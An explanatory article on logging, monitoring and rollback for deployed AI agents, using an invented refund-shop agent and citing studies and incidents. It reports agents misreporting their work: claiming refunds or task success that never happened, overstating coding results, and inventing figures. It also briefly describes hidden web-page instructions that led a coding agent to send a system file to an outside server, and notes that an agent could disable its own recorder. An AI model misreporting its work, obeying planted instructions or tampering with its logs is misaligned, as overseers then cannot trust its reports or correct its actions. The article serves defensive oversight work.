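# Monitoring the logs of deployed AI agents, and planning for rollback and failure

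## Agent logs, monitoring and rollback: what the terms mean

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using ordinary software tools such as database queries, payment services, file editors and mail servers. A side effect is a change that an agent makes outside itself. Because a deployed agent can cause side effects, its mistakes can do more harm than incorrect text alone. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data and sent messages as irreversible actions.

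Such an agent usually has a provider, which supplies the model or the agent, and a deployer, which uses it in its own operations. Either may keep a log, which is a stored, time-ordered record of what the agent received, produced and did. A monitor is anything that checks the log and can raise an alert, whether it is a fixed rule, a statistical test, another model or a person.

### An invented refund agent

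The calculations from here on use an invented example, an online shop whose agent answers customers' requests. The agent handles 10,000 runs a day, where a run is one execution on one task, from request to end. It can look up orders, issue refunds, change delivery addresses and send emails. Normally 4% of runs end in a refund, which makes 400 refunds a day. At an average of $60 each, they total $24,000.

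Fault A begins when someone changes the agent's instructions and it starts refunding 5% of runs instead of 4%. The shop then pays out 100 extra refunds, or $6,000, every day, though each refund may look normal on its own. Fault B is rarer and worse. One run in 1,000, or ten a day, contains a serious error, such as changing the address on the wrong customer's account. These errors barely change any average, but each is plainly visible to anyone who reads the run.

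At least one reported case resembles Fault A. According to Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian summary of a CNBC report, IBM found a customer-service agent that had begun to approve refunds outside policy after such approvals drew good reviews. The summary gives no sums or dates, so it is evidence that this kind of fault occurs but shows little about its size.

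### One run, and what it leaves in the log

Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI agent that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent's language model only produces text, so it acts on the shop's systems by writing a tool call, which is a request to an outside function. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the call and passes the result back to the model. The model then writes another tool call or a final answer.

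OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for records of software activity, has names for these stages. A trace is the linked record of the whole run, and a span is one timed step within it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define one entry for the agent's run and point to another for each tool call. A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, covers a single call to the model. If the shop records everything, the kettle request leaves roughly this:

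| What happens | What the log gains |
|---|---|
| The customer's request arrives | A span for the whole run opens, with the agent's name and version and a conversation identifier |
| The model reads the request and asks for the order | A model span: model name, amount of text in and out, the tool call itself |
| The harness queries the order database | A tool span: order number, the record that came back, time taken |
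| The model reads the record and asks for a $60 refund | A second model span |
| The payment service pays | A tool span: amount and confirmation. This is the first side effect |
| The model drafts an email and the harness sends it | A model span and a tool span. This is the second side effect |
| The model writes its closing message | A last model span; the run's span closes, with an error type if the run failed |

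Many logs hold less than this. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes the structured part of an agent log (span types, model names, the links between steps) from the free text inside it, such as questions and model messages. OpenTelemetry makes the free text optional, partly because it is likely to contain personal data. The agent's instructions are optional too. Fault A starts with a changed instruction, so a shop using the default settings would have timings and word counts for every run but no copy of that instruction.

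### Why ordinary software monitoring misses agent faults

Conventional monitoring checks whether servers respond, how quickly they respond, and how many requests end in an error. The kettle run would pass all of those checks even if the customer had no right to a refund, because the payment service received a valid request and paid the refund.

Sometimes the fault comes from a tool the agent uses. An API, the interface through which one program calls another, can return a response that is well formed and carries the status code 200 (the web's standard code for success) but contains the wrong number. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) calls this a silent API failure. To see how often these failures occur, Li and Guo (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent 219 deliberately altered requests to live commercial APIs from 27 vendors. When a request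 broke a rule that a machine could check, the API returned an error in all 111 cases. When the rule existed only in prose documentation, 44 of 61 requests failed silently. Agents that met these silent failures noticed them in 12% of cases and repaired none. In 41% of cases they wrongly told the user that nothing matched, and in another 12% they invented a figure. Both researchers list an affiliation with Monid, whose platform carried the requests, but they have published the code and the transcripts.

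*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* reports that, in its tests, agents warned about a suspect result still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time. A short prompt allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%.

The agent's own account of a run can be wrong as well. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared what agents claimed with what the database contained in 9,876 recorded runs from a customer-service test set with simulated customers. Typically, the agent announces a refund that isn't in the database. Advani calls this false success, and it made up 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. Because most runs succeeded, false successes were about 6% of all runs across the test set. They made up 3% of failures in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result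 independently. Advani sorted the runs by matching phrases in the closing message, a method that agreed with human readers on 91.5% of a sample.

Evidence from live systems is thinner. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system, which had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. The faults stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person looking at the output caught about 70% of them. In one case, a logging bug fed an error page to the model, which then wrote a confident industry analysis of a platform crisis that had never happened. Wu built and runs the system and included only incidents that had a silent phase, so the 70% figure can't be generalized beyond silent faults in that system.

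### Why testing before release is not enough

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that tests before deployment can miss how an agent behaves in use, because most take place in controlled settings and the same input can produce different behaviour. The report defines post-deployment as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation", so a shop that sends a twentieth of its requests to a new agent is already in this phase. Monitoring means any type of measurement, continuous or not. The report's definition of post-deployment monitoring covers the AI system and the components it interacts with directly, but not wider matters such as adoption across the economy.

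*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) illustrates the variation with an agent that handles the same refund query under the same policy five times and approves it three times. When *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 identical tasks, the results varied on 18% of them for the most consistent model and on 46% for the least consistent. In a wider set of 87 tasks, 24 passed at least once and only 12 passed every time. The agent's actions vary too. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which ten runs of one task produced between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions.

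A deployer cannot fully remove this variation. Models have a temperature setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, but *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) notes that some variation remains even at zero. It comes from the provider, which may store the model's numbers at lower precision, group requests together and spread them over machines. Over three repeats in the same paper, each model's overall pass rate had a standard deviation of only 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. Because rates over many runs stay fairly steady even when single runs vary, a deployer can set a baseline, which is a measure of normal behaviour against which to compare new behaviour.

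Tighter constraints reduce the variation. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a gate that checks each plan before the agent calls a tool and rejects any plan that does not fit a fixed format. Measured reproducibility was perfect in all four test conditions. But a perfectly reproducible agent can still be wrong, and under Fault A it would grant the same unjustified refund every time.

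Conditions of use change too. Customers rephrase their requests, add irrelevant detail and correct themselves halfway, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds infrastructure problems: timeouts, rate limits, partial responses and changes to data formats. Tests can also miss a fault because it is rare. Fault B occurs in one run in 1,000, so the chance that 500 realistic test cases show it at least once is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The shop would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance, whereas live traffic produces ten examples on the first day.

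Anthropic had a problem similar to Fault A in April 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company's engineers added an instruction to its coding agent that limited the length of replies. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. The company ran a broader set of tests only after the release, found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it.

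### From detection to learning

The work after release falls into five stages. Detection is when a monitor flags a problem or a person notices one. Diagnosis finds the cause and the runs it affected. Containment stops the fault from doing further harm before anyone starts repairs. Recovery restores sound service and deals with the damage. Learning changes the tests, monitors and procedures to prevent the same fault from recurring.

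The Claude Code episode shows most of the stages. The new instruction was the last of three faulty changes. Anthropic had made the other two in March and fixed both by April 10, then added the instruction on April 16. Detection was slow. Users had complained since early March, but Anthropic at first found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation. For diagnosis, engineers removed lines from the instructions and measured the effect of each. Withdrawing the bad line both contained that fault and began the recovery. The company then reset all subscribers' usage limits and said it would run broader tests on every change to the instructions and release risky changes gradually.

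The order of these steps depends on the stakes. If the refund agent is changing addresses on strangers' accounts, the shop should remove its access to the address tool at once and look for the cause afterwards. Fault A costs about $250 an hour, and an hour of diagnosis before containing the fault may well be worth that. Some monitors handle both detection and containment. Partnership on AI uses the term "real-time failure detection" for automated systems that follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and either halt it or call in a person. The fallback is the reduced or manual service that answers customers while the agent is off.

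For the learning stage, Wu splits each cause into a trigger (what started the fault), an amplifier (what spread it) and a concealer (what hid it). Wu also argues that every incident report should record how long the fault went unnoticed and who noticed it. These may be the two most useful details in a report on a fault that raised no alarm.

### Three operations with one name

Engineers use the word "rollback" for three different operations, and a plan that confuses them will leave damage in place.

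Version rollback returns the agent's model, instructions, tools or settings to an earlier state. If the shop restores the old instructions, the refund rate should return to 4%. But if Fault A has run for three days, the shop has already paid about 300 extra refunds, worth $18,000, and version rollback does not recover that money.

Restoring saved state reverts data to an earlier version. A checkpoint is a saved state of the agent or its environment, such as a midnight copy of the order database. If the shop discovers at noon that the agent has overwritten addresses, it can load that copy to recover the old ones. It will also lose every genuine order placed since midnight, unless it can restore only the damaged records. Loading the copy does not change the payment company's records or remove emails already sent to customers.

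An action that cannot be erased can only be offset by a new one, called a compensating action. For example, a shop can charge a mistaken refund back to the customer, or send a second email to correct the first. Repeating a correction would do further harm, so each request should carry an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment service recognise repeats and carry out the request only once.

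Compensation also requires knowing which actions were wrong, which is difficult with Fault A. The log lists 500 refunds for the day and, judging by the baseline, 100 of them are probably too many, but nothing marks which 100. Someone has to check the runs against the refund policy. Irregular behaviour makes that harder. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* observes that an agent that uses the same kinds of actions in a changing order complicates rollback even when its results are correct.

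### What agents inherit from older systems

Little of this vocabulary is new. Rao and colleagues trace post-release monitoring to DevOps and its later counterpart for machine learning, MLOps. DevOps, which was taking shape by 2008, is the practice of running software development and operations as one process. Rao and colleagues add that DevOps and MLOps tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need. Written reviews after an incident come from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Silent faults have a precedent in the "gray failure" of cloud systems, where a component degrades while its health checks stay normal.

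The use of logs and checkpoints for recovery comes from databases. A database typically writes each change to a log before making it permanent. After a crash, it starts from the last checkpoint and uses the log to redo finished transactions and undo unfinished ones. This works because the database controls all the data involved and because repeating a logged change gives the same result. Neither condition holds for an agent. The shop can read in the log what the agent did in the kettle run, but if it starts the run again, the agent may choose differently, and any refund it issues will pay out real money.

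## What to record, and how to keep the record trustworthy

A deployer cannot count on repeating a run to find out what happened, so anything left out of the log is usually lost. But each extra field that holds customer data, such as addresses or complaints, puts that data in one more place that someone has to protect.

Wang and colleagues survey 16 logging systems and compare where in a run each one records, what it keeps and how it captures the information. All 16 come from research papers, so they may not represent what companies use.

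### Where in the run to record

The shop could keep one record per run, with the start time, end time and outcome. That is enough to calculate the share of runs that end in a refund, and so to notice Fault A, but it doesn't show which refunds broke the policy.

Recording each call to the model or to a tool gives that detail. The kettle run produces eight records: four for model calls, three for tool calls and one for the run itself. If that is typical, 10,000 runs a day produce about 80,000 records. Each record needs the run's identifier. Without it, the payment record shows that somebody received $60, but nobody can find the request that led to the payment.

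Messages between agents are harder to trace. Suppose one of the shop's agents talks to the customer and another holds the payment tool. The first agent sends a message asking for a full refund. The payment agent's log then contains a proper instruction and a matching payment, while the first agent's log contains a conversation and no payment. If the refund was wrong, neither log alone shows why. To connect them, the first agent has to send its run and step identifiers with the message, and the payment agent has to copy them into its own records. The W3C Trace Context web standard sets a format for passing such identifiers between programs.

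Wang and colleagues find that recording individual calls is common among the systems they compare, but that these systems preserve the links between agents much less consistently. They argue that a log needs to preserve who took part in an exchange and how the participants were related, as well as both ends of the exchange.

### What to keep about each step

Inputs and results matter most. The input to a model call is everything the model read: the instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the tools returned. The input to a tool call is the request. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* lists tool calls and their results as optional content. If content recording were switched off, the kettle run's log would show a successful call to the payment tool but not the $60, because the amount is part of the request.

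Full content takes up space, mostly because each model call sends the instructions again. If the instructions take up 20 kilobytes and each of 10,000 daily runs makes four calls, the same text is written 40,000 times a day, which adds up to 800 megabytes. The shop can instead store each version of the instructions once and put only its hash, a short string computed from the text, in the records. For practical purposes, no two texts share a hash, so any change to the instructions gives a new one.

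Besides the instructions, the record should identify the version of each tool, the settings and the model, since these can also change. A provider may use one name for a series of model versions, so OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested (e.g. "gpt-4") and the model that produced the response (e.g. "gpt-4-0613"). The field for the provider's name is less reliable. OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider may differ from the real one, because many companies offer their models through an interface that copies OpenAI's.

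Start and end times show the order of events. Token counts show what each call cost, because providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). They also help reveal some faults, such as an agent that keeps repeating a failing call and so uses far more tokens than normal. The reason the model stopped writing is also worth recording, since the value "length" means the reply reached its limit and may be incomplete.

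Many models write out some reasoning before they act. In the kettle run, this might include the delivery date and the clause of the refund policy that supposedly applies. If the clause doesn't exist, an investigator can find a likely cause within minutes. But the action may have had causes other than the stated reasoning, and some providers return a summary of the reasoning instead of the original. Wang and colleagues describe a format called the Agent Execution Record, which has separate fields for what the agent intended, observed and inferred. This makes it easier to compare what the agent claimed to have seen with what the tool returned.

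Permissions and approvals should have their own fields in the log. Suppose a shop's agent issues a $600 refund. If the agent's limit was $100, the limit failed, but if somebody had set it at $1,000, the agent stayed within its permissions and the limit was too high. The shop can tell which happened only if it recorded the limit in force at the time, since somebody may have changed it afterwards.

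In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that fewer systems record an agent's reasoning and permissions than its inputs, results and timings. They explain that software can observe inputs and results directly as the agent works, but reasoning and permissions enter the log only if someone exposes them or ties them to the action. Later processing cannot fully recover what was not logged. A tool called Watson reconstructs an agent's reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but Wang and colleagues note that this reconstruction is an inference and did not come from the agent.

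### Recording from inside or outside the agent

The usual method is to add recording code to the framework that runs the agent. This code wraps each function and logs when it starts and ends. Because it runs beside the agent, it has access to the instructions, the conversation and the current step of the plan. But it can miss what happens outside the framework. For example, if a coding agent runs a command that starts a script, and the script deletes a hundred files, the framework's log would show only one tool call that finished without an error.

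A gateway is a program that passes requests and replies between the agent and its tools. It records each one exactly, whichever framework the agent uses. It receives little of the conversation, so the agent has to send the run's identifier with each request. A gateway also can't record calls that bypass it. The shop can prevent this for refunds by giving the payment service's password only to the gateway, so that the agent can't pay a refund without leaving a record.

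The third place to record is the operating system. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder that does this without changes to the agent's code. It uses eBPF, which lets an administrator attach small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Before running each program, the kernel checks that it will finish and will not corrupt memory.

AgentSight collects two streams of information. The first is the text that passes between the agent and its model. This text is encrypted on the network, but the agent's machine handles it in readable form just before encrypting it and just after decrypting it. AgentSight copies the text at those points by attaching probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt it in common libraries such as OpenSSL. The second stream consists of kernel events, such as a program starting, a file opening or a network connection. A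 busy machine produces very many of these, so AgentSight tracks which programs the agent started, directly or through other programs, and discards events from all other programs before they leave the kernel.

It then links the two streams using three clues. It checks whether the program responsible for an event descends from the agent, and whether the event came shortly after a reply from the model, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. It also looks for matching details, such as a filename in the reply that reappears when a program opens a file. A second language model then checks the combined record for problems.

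In one test, a web page contained hidden instructions that led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence and merged 521 events into 37. In another, it followed six coding agents working on the same project and showed that they were delaying each other by locking files. These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how many links it missed or got wrong, and timing alone can link unrelated events that happened close together.

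The reported slowdown averaged 2.9% over three tasks, ranging from 0.4% for compiling a project to 4.9% for writing code. The 4.9% is about one second on a 23-second task. Each task ran only three times in each condition, and a model's response time can easily vary by a second, so the slowdown is probably small, but its exact size is uncertain.

AgentSight's kernel events would add little for the refund agent. They would show a connection to the payment company but not the refund itself, which happens on that company's computers. The method suits agents that run commands and edit files. It also requires control of the machine the agent runs on, which a deployer lacks if the provider hosts the agent.

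On October 30, OpenTelemetry (2026) announced the first stable version of a production tool based on the same technology. The tool records calls to the main model providers and to tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. It runs only on Linux and needs administrator rights or similar privileges. OpenTelemetry recommends ordinary recording code for business events and other details that are not visible from outside. For the shop, these would include the reason for a refund.

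| Where the recorder sits | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's framework | Instructions, conversation, stated reasoning, tool requests | What other programs do after the agent starts them |
| At a gateway | The exact request and reply, and the permission check | The conversation, and calls that go around the gateway |
| In the operating system | Programs, files and connections, and in AgentSight's case the model's text | Business meaning, and anything on another company's servers |

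In Wang and colleagues' comparison, most systems record from inside the agent and fewer record from outside. Their survey cites only two that do both. The shop would benefit from doing both, using framework code to record the conversation and a gateway to record payments and address changes. If the two records of a refund differ, there is a fault in either the agent or the log.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions and their present status

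OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI only specify the name and meaning of each piece of information. Other software does the recording. If two frameworks both put the model's name under `gen_ai.request.model`, one monitor can read both logs. Besides the spans in the kettle run, the conventions cover MCP exchanges and provide a standard place to store evaluation scores.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still a draft, with the official status "Development". In May, Greptime (2026), a database vendor, found no public timetable for a stable version. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that in June the project moved the conventions to their own repository, so that they can change without waiting for the main release cycle. The old address now holds only OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a short notice with a link. The new repository had published no official release by August 21,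 according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a post for the software company TrueFoundry.

OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai` conventions are still a draft, so field names can change. Version 1.37, for example, replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. To avoid breaking existing monitors, OpenTelemetry tells older recording libraries to keep their old field names until the user sets a switch. Two parts of the same organization can therefore follow the rules and still record the same fact under different names. A monitor that checks only one name will miss the records stored under the other, and may raise no error. Some libraries also use the right name with the wrong data type.

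These problems don't justify inventing a private vocabulary, which would share them and have no outside support. The shop should store the version of the conventions with its records. After each software update, it should also send a test request through the agent and inspect the raw log.

### One refund, field by field

This is a complete record of the payment step in the kettle run. All the values are invented.

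| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 48,213 | A gap in the numbers reveals a missing record |
| Run and step | Run 7f3a, step 5, requested by step 4 | Leads back to the model call that asked for the refund |
| Conversation | conv_20931 | Finds the customer's messages |
| Start and end | October 5, 2026, 14:02:11.340 to 14:02:12.105 UTC | Puts events in order |
| Agent | refund-agent, version 3.4.1 | Identifies the release |
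| Instructions | Version 27, hash c41e… | Finds every run under a faulty instruction |
| Model requested | model-x | Shows the shop's setting |
| Model that answered | model-x-2026-08-14 | Reveals a change by the provider |
| Tokens | 2,140 in, 85 out, at step 4 | Cost of the decision |
| Tool | issue_refund, version 2.1 | Separates tool faults from agent faults |
| Request | Order 88102, $60.00, arrived damaged | What the agent asked for |
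| Stated reasoning | "Reported on day 3, section 2 applies" | Lets a reviewer check the policy |
| Permission | Rule 7: refunds up to $100 | The limit in force at the time |
| Approver | Automatic, under rule 7 | Who or what allowed the payment |
| State before | Paid $60.00, refunded $0.00, order revision 4 | What a repair should restore or offset |
| Idempotency key | refund-88102-1 | Makes it safe to repeat the request |
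| Result | Paid, confirmation RF-5519 | Finds the payment in the other company's records |
| State after | Refunded $60.00, order revision 5 | Confirms the change |
| Error type | None | Supports ordinary error monitoring |
| Recorder | Payment gateway | Shows which capture point made the record |
| Previous record's hash | 9b02… | Connects this record to the one before |
| This record's hash | e7d4… | Reveals later changes |

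OpenTelemetry has standard names for the agent and its version, the conversation, the two model names, the token counts and the type of error. The shop has to define its own fields for the information recovery depends on most: the permission, the approver, the state before the action and the idempotency key.

The state before the change is simple for a refund. For an address change, it is the customer's old address, which the shop would need to correct the account under Fault B. The revision number shows whether the order has changed since the agent's edit. If the order is still at revision 5, it hasn't, and the shop can safely restore the earlier values. If it has reached revision 6, someone may already have corrected the error, and restoring the old values would undo the correction.

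The gateway should log the request, the prior state and the idempotency key before it contacts the payment service, and add the result afterwards. If it crashes in between, the log will contain a request with no result, and nobody will know whether the customer has the money. Because the key is in the log, the shop can send the request again with the same key without risking a second payment. If the gateway logged everything at the end, the crash would erase the key too.

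The record should mark automatic approvals as automatic. If the approver field for a refund is blank, a reader can't tell whether a rule allowed the refund or somebody skipped the check. When an employee approves a larger refund, the record should include the employee's user account, the time and the text shown on the approval screen. The agent may have written that text, and if it was wrong, the employee approved something other than what the agent then did.

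Copying details such as the instruction version into every record is tedious and easy to get wrong. A change that OpenTelemetry adopted in June should help. According to Datadog, it will let a program attach a field to a whole stretch of activity, and every record in that stretch will inherit the field. The libraries for each programming language still have to add the feature.

### Protecting the log from changes

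An agent can damage its own log by accident. If a coding agent keeps its log on the disk where it works, a command to free up space may delete it. The agent's tools should therefore have no access to the log. The harness or gateway should send each record straight to storage under a separate account, using a password that lets it add records but not change or remove them. Many storage services can also block all deletions until a set date, even by an administrator.

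An agent with administrator rights can switch off a recorder on the same machine. Zheng and colleagues describe the boundaries where AgentSight records as "tamper-proof", which is too strong for such an agent. The records are safe only once they have left the machine.

A hash chain makes changes visible. The program computes each record's hash from the record's own text together with the hash of the record before it:

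hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ + rₙ)

Here rₙ is the text of record n, H is the hash function, and the plus sign means joining the two pieces of text. If someone changes $60 to $600 in record 48,213, its hash no longer matches. Correcting that hash makes the next one wrong, and so on through the last record of the day.

On its own, a hash chain will reveal accidental damage and careless edits, but it will not stop a competent forger. A forger with full access to the storage would have to recompute the hashes of the altered record and the 31,787 that follow it. At 5 kilobytes each, that is about 160 megabytes of text, which a laptop can hash in about a second.

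The remedy is to send the latest hash every hour to someone outside the shop's control, such as an auditor. If anyone then rewrites an earlier record, the chain will no longer match the auditor's copy. A forger can change only the records made since the last hourly hash without being detected. If traffic is even through the day, that is about 1,700 records on average and at most about 3,300.

Even with outside copies, the chain proves only that the records have not changed since the shop sent out a hash that covers them. They may have been false from the start. If the gateway wrote $60 when the payment service paid $600, the chain will preserve the mistake. It also cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded. The shop still needs a second copy of the log because the chain cannot restore records that are altered or lost.

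### Checking the log against other systems

The payment company keeps its own record of every refund, which the agent cannot alter. Each night the shop can match its log against that record, refund by refund, using the confirmation number or the idempotency key. Comparing only the totals can hide discrepancies. Suppose the log lists 400 refunds and the payment company lists 402. Matching them might show 399 refunds on both lists, one only in the log and three only at the payment company, which makes four discrepancies to explain even though the totals differ by two.

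A refund that appears only in the log may be a payment that failed after the gateway recorded it as successful. This resembles the false successes Advani counted, in which agents announced refunds that were not in the database. A refund that appears only in the payment company's records is more worrying, because either the recorder failed or someone issued the refund by another route. Telling these apart requires giving the agent its own account with the payment service, so that staff refunds appear under a different name. Some mismatches are harmless, such as when a payment made just before midnight falls on different days in the two systems.

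The same check works for databases. Most can log every change and the account that made it. If the agent has its own account, the shop can compare the changes made by that account with the tool calls in the agent's log. A changed row with no matching tool call means the agent's log is incomplete.

Fault A would pass all these checks, because every extra refund is a real payment and appears correctly in both systems. Matching records can confirm that an action happened, but someone still has to judge whether the agent should have taken it.

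OpenTelemetry points out that an empty dashboard may mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Numbering the records reveals a gap in the middle of a sequence, but not a recorder that has stopped altogether. To detect a stopped recorder, the shop can have it send a short signal every minute and set up a separate alert for when one fails to arrive. A harmless test order every hour would check more of the path, from the agent through the gateway to storage.

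### Why the agent's later explanation is not a log

An agent's explanation after an incident is unreliable evidence of why it acted, even though it will usually be fluent. The model has no memory of the run beyond the text in front of it. If the harness supplies the old conversation, the model reads it and writes a plausible account, much as it could for another agent's conversation. If the provider has updated the model since the incident, the explanation comes from a different model. The wording of the question can also shape the answer. Asking "Why did you ignore the policy?" can lead the agent to say that it ignored the policy, whether or not it did.

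A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong, even immediately afterwards. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. They found two parallel processes, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

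An explanation the agent gives after acting can still suggest where to look. The shop should store it separately from the run's own records, with the date and the question that prompted it. Otherwise someone may later mistake it for reasoning that the agent wrote before acting.

### Keeping private information out of the log, or out of view

A full log of the refund agent's work contains names, addresses, order histories and anything else customers mention, which may include their health or family troubles. Wang at TrueFoundry recommends that deployers decide, before turning on content logging, which systems may capture content, what to filter out, where it may go, how long to keep it and who may read it. An operating-system recorder like AgentSight needs particular care because it copies the model's text even when the framework's own content setting is off.

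Redaction means removing private details before storage. Software can find card numbers and email addresses by their format, but it is much worse at finding private details in free text, where "my neighbour at number 12 took the parcel" identifies someone without naming them. Redaction can also destroy evidence. In Fault B, the agent changes the address on the wrong customer's account. If the log replaces both customers' details with the word "removed", it no longer shows that the agent changed the wrong account.

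The shop can avoid that by replacing each customer with a code that stays the same throughout the log. If the customer in the conversation is C-551 and the owner of the changed account is C-902, a reviewer can see the mismatch without knowing either name. The code shouldn't be an ordinary hash of the email address, because anyone with a list of addresses could compute their hashes and look for matches. The program should mix a secret key into the hash, and the shop should keep that key separate from the log. The log still isn't anonymous, because someone who holds the key or recognises the story can identify the customer.

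Recovery sometimes requires the real details. The shop can't restore an old address from a code, for example. It can encrypt such fields and store them apart from the rest of the log, leaving timings and versions open to all its engineers. OpenTelemetry partly supports this with an optional event that carries the content of a model call separately from the trace. Only a few people should be able to open the encrypted fields, they should have to give a reason, and the system should record each access.

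If a customer asks the shop to erase her messages, removing them from a record changes that record's hash and breaks the hash chain. The shop can avoid this by storing each message elsewhere and putting only its hash in the record, so that deleting the message leaves the chain intact. Short items such as phone numbers need a random string added before hashing, because a computer could otherwise work out the number from its hash by trying every possible number. The shop must delete that string along with the message. How long it may keep the rest of the record depends partly on the law.

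Analysts can also study the log without reading individual conversations. Anthropic described a system for this, Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops any group that covers too few conversations or accounts, and sorts the rest into broader and narrower topics. Analysts see only these groups. In Anthropic's test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

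For the shop, a system like this might catch Fault A, because a group of refund requests that normally leads to 400 payments a day would start leading to 500. It would be much less useful against Fault B. Ten faulty runs among 10,000 are unlikely to form their own group, and even if they did, a minimum group size of 50 would exclude them. Their summaries would also look harmless, because each would probably describe a customer asking to change a delivery address and the agent changing one, but leave out that the changed address belonged to somebody else.

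## Finding faults with rules and statistics

At 10,000 runs a day, the first checks on a log have to be automatic. Fixed rules are the simplest because they work without any history of the agent's normal behavior. Statistical checks require that history, but they can reveal small shifts such as Fault A.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a condition written in advance that a program tests on every run. The refund agent has four tools, so a request for any other tool breaks a rule. A request beyond the agent's permissions also breaks one. *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs that go wrong without any attack, gives the example of an agent with read-only access that tries to edit. The gateway can test the rule and refuse the request before anything happens, while a program that tests the stored log can only report the request afterwards.

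Spending caps limit the damage from a runaway agent. The shop normally refunds $24,000 a day and might stop all automatic refunds at $36,000. Fault A would raise the total to about $30,000, which is below the cap. A $28,000 cap would stop it but would also cut off refunds on any day with a sixth more traffic than usual.

If the payment service doesn't respond, a second attempt with the same idempotency key is sensible, but a tenth is probably a fault. A second attempt with a new key may refund the customer twice, so the shop should flag any order with two successful refunds under different keys.

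Other rules compare what the agent reported with what its tools returned. In one *HINTBench* example, two of five uploads fail, but the agent reports that all five files uploaded. For the shop, the rule would flag any run in which the agent reports a refund in its closing message but the log contains no successful call to the refund tool.

These mismatches can be common. Besides customer-service runs, Advani studied coding agents that worked in simulated email, payment and shopping apps and recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had recorded "success". Typically it had read a lot of data and declared the task complete without changing anything. A rule could flag those runs by looking for a claim of success with no call that changes data.

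A rule that compares an agent's claims with tool errors would miss subtler overstatements. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 claims, 69.3% of those it examined, as overstating what the work had achieved. One agent reported that all tasks were complete after two tests passed, although under one condition its code stopped before a required step. No tool had returned an error, so the log contained nothing for a rule to compare with the claim.

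*RUIBench* (2026) found the same problem in robot tasks. When Claude Code controlled the robot, 82.1% of failed episodes ended in a claim of completion, and when Codex did, 70.9%. Reporting each failed action back to the agent reduced such claims only from 87.5% to 81.2% of failures. The agents made most of the false claims without looking at the scene again. This suggests a more useful rule for the shop, which could require its agent to look up the order again after every refund and flag any run that ends without that check.

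### Detecting loops

An agent can also waste time and money even when every call it makes is permitted. It might search for an order, find nothing, and rephrase the search forty times. Counting calls is a poor test for this waste, because an agent comparing the share prices of five companies has good reason to call the same tool five times. In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) call useful repetition a productive cycle and wasteful repetition a bad cycle, and combine two tests to tell them apart.

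The first test puts the steps of a run in time order and counts how often each sequence of three or more steps recurs. If the count for any sequence exceeds the run's average by more than half a standard deviation, the run goes on to the second test. A model then converts the output of each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The program compares the embeddings of related steps and reports a bad cycle if their similarity exceeds 0.83, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

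George and colleagues tried this on a stock-market assistant. They asked it 525 questions under each of three versions of its instructions, for a total of 1,575 runs, and labelled 57 of the runs as bad cycles. In the results below, precision is the share of alerts that point to a real fault, and F1 combines precision with the share of faults that were detected.

| Test | Bad cycles found, out of 57 | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
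|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences only | 50 | about 115 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Similar content only | 52 | 267 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Both | 49 | about 30 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

Combining the tests removed most of the false alarms and lost very few detections. Many of the false alarms from the content test alone came from price histories, which get similar embeddings even when the companies' prices differ greatly. The scores probably overstate performance somewhat, because George and colleagues report the best thresholds they found and don't mention checking them on separate runs.

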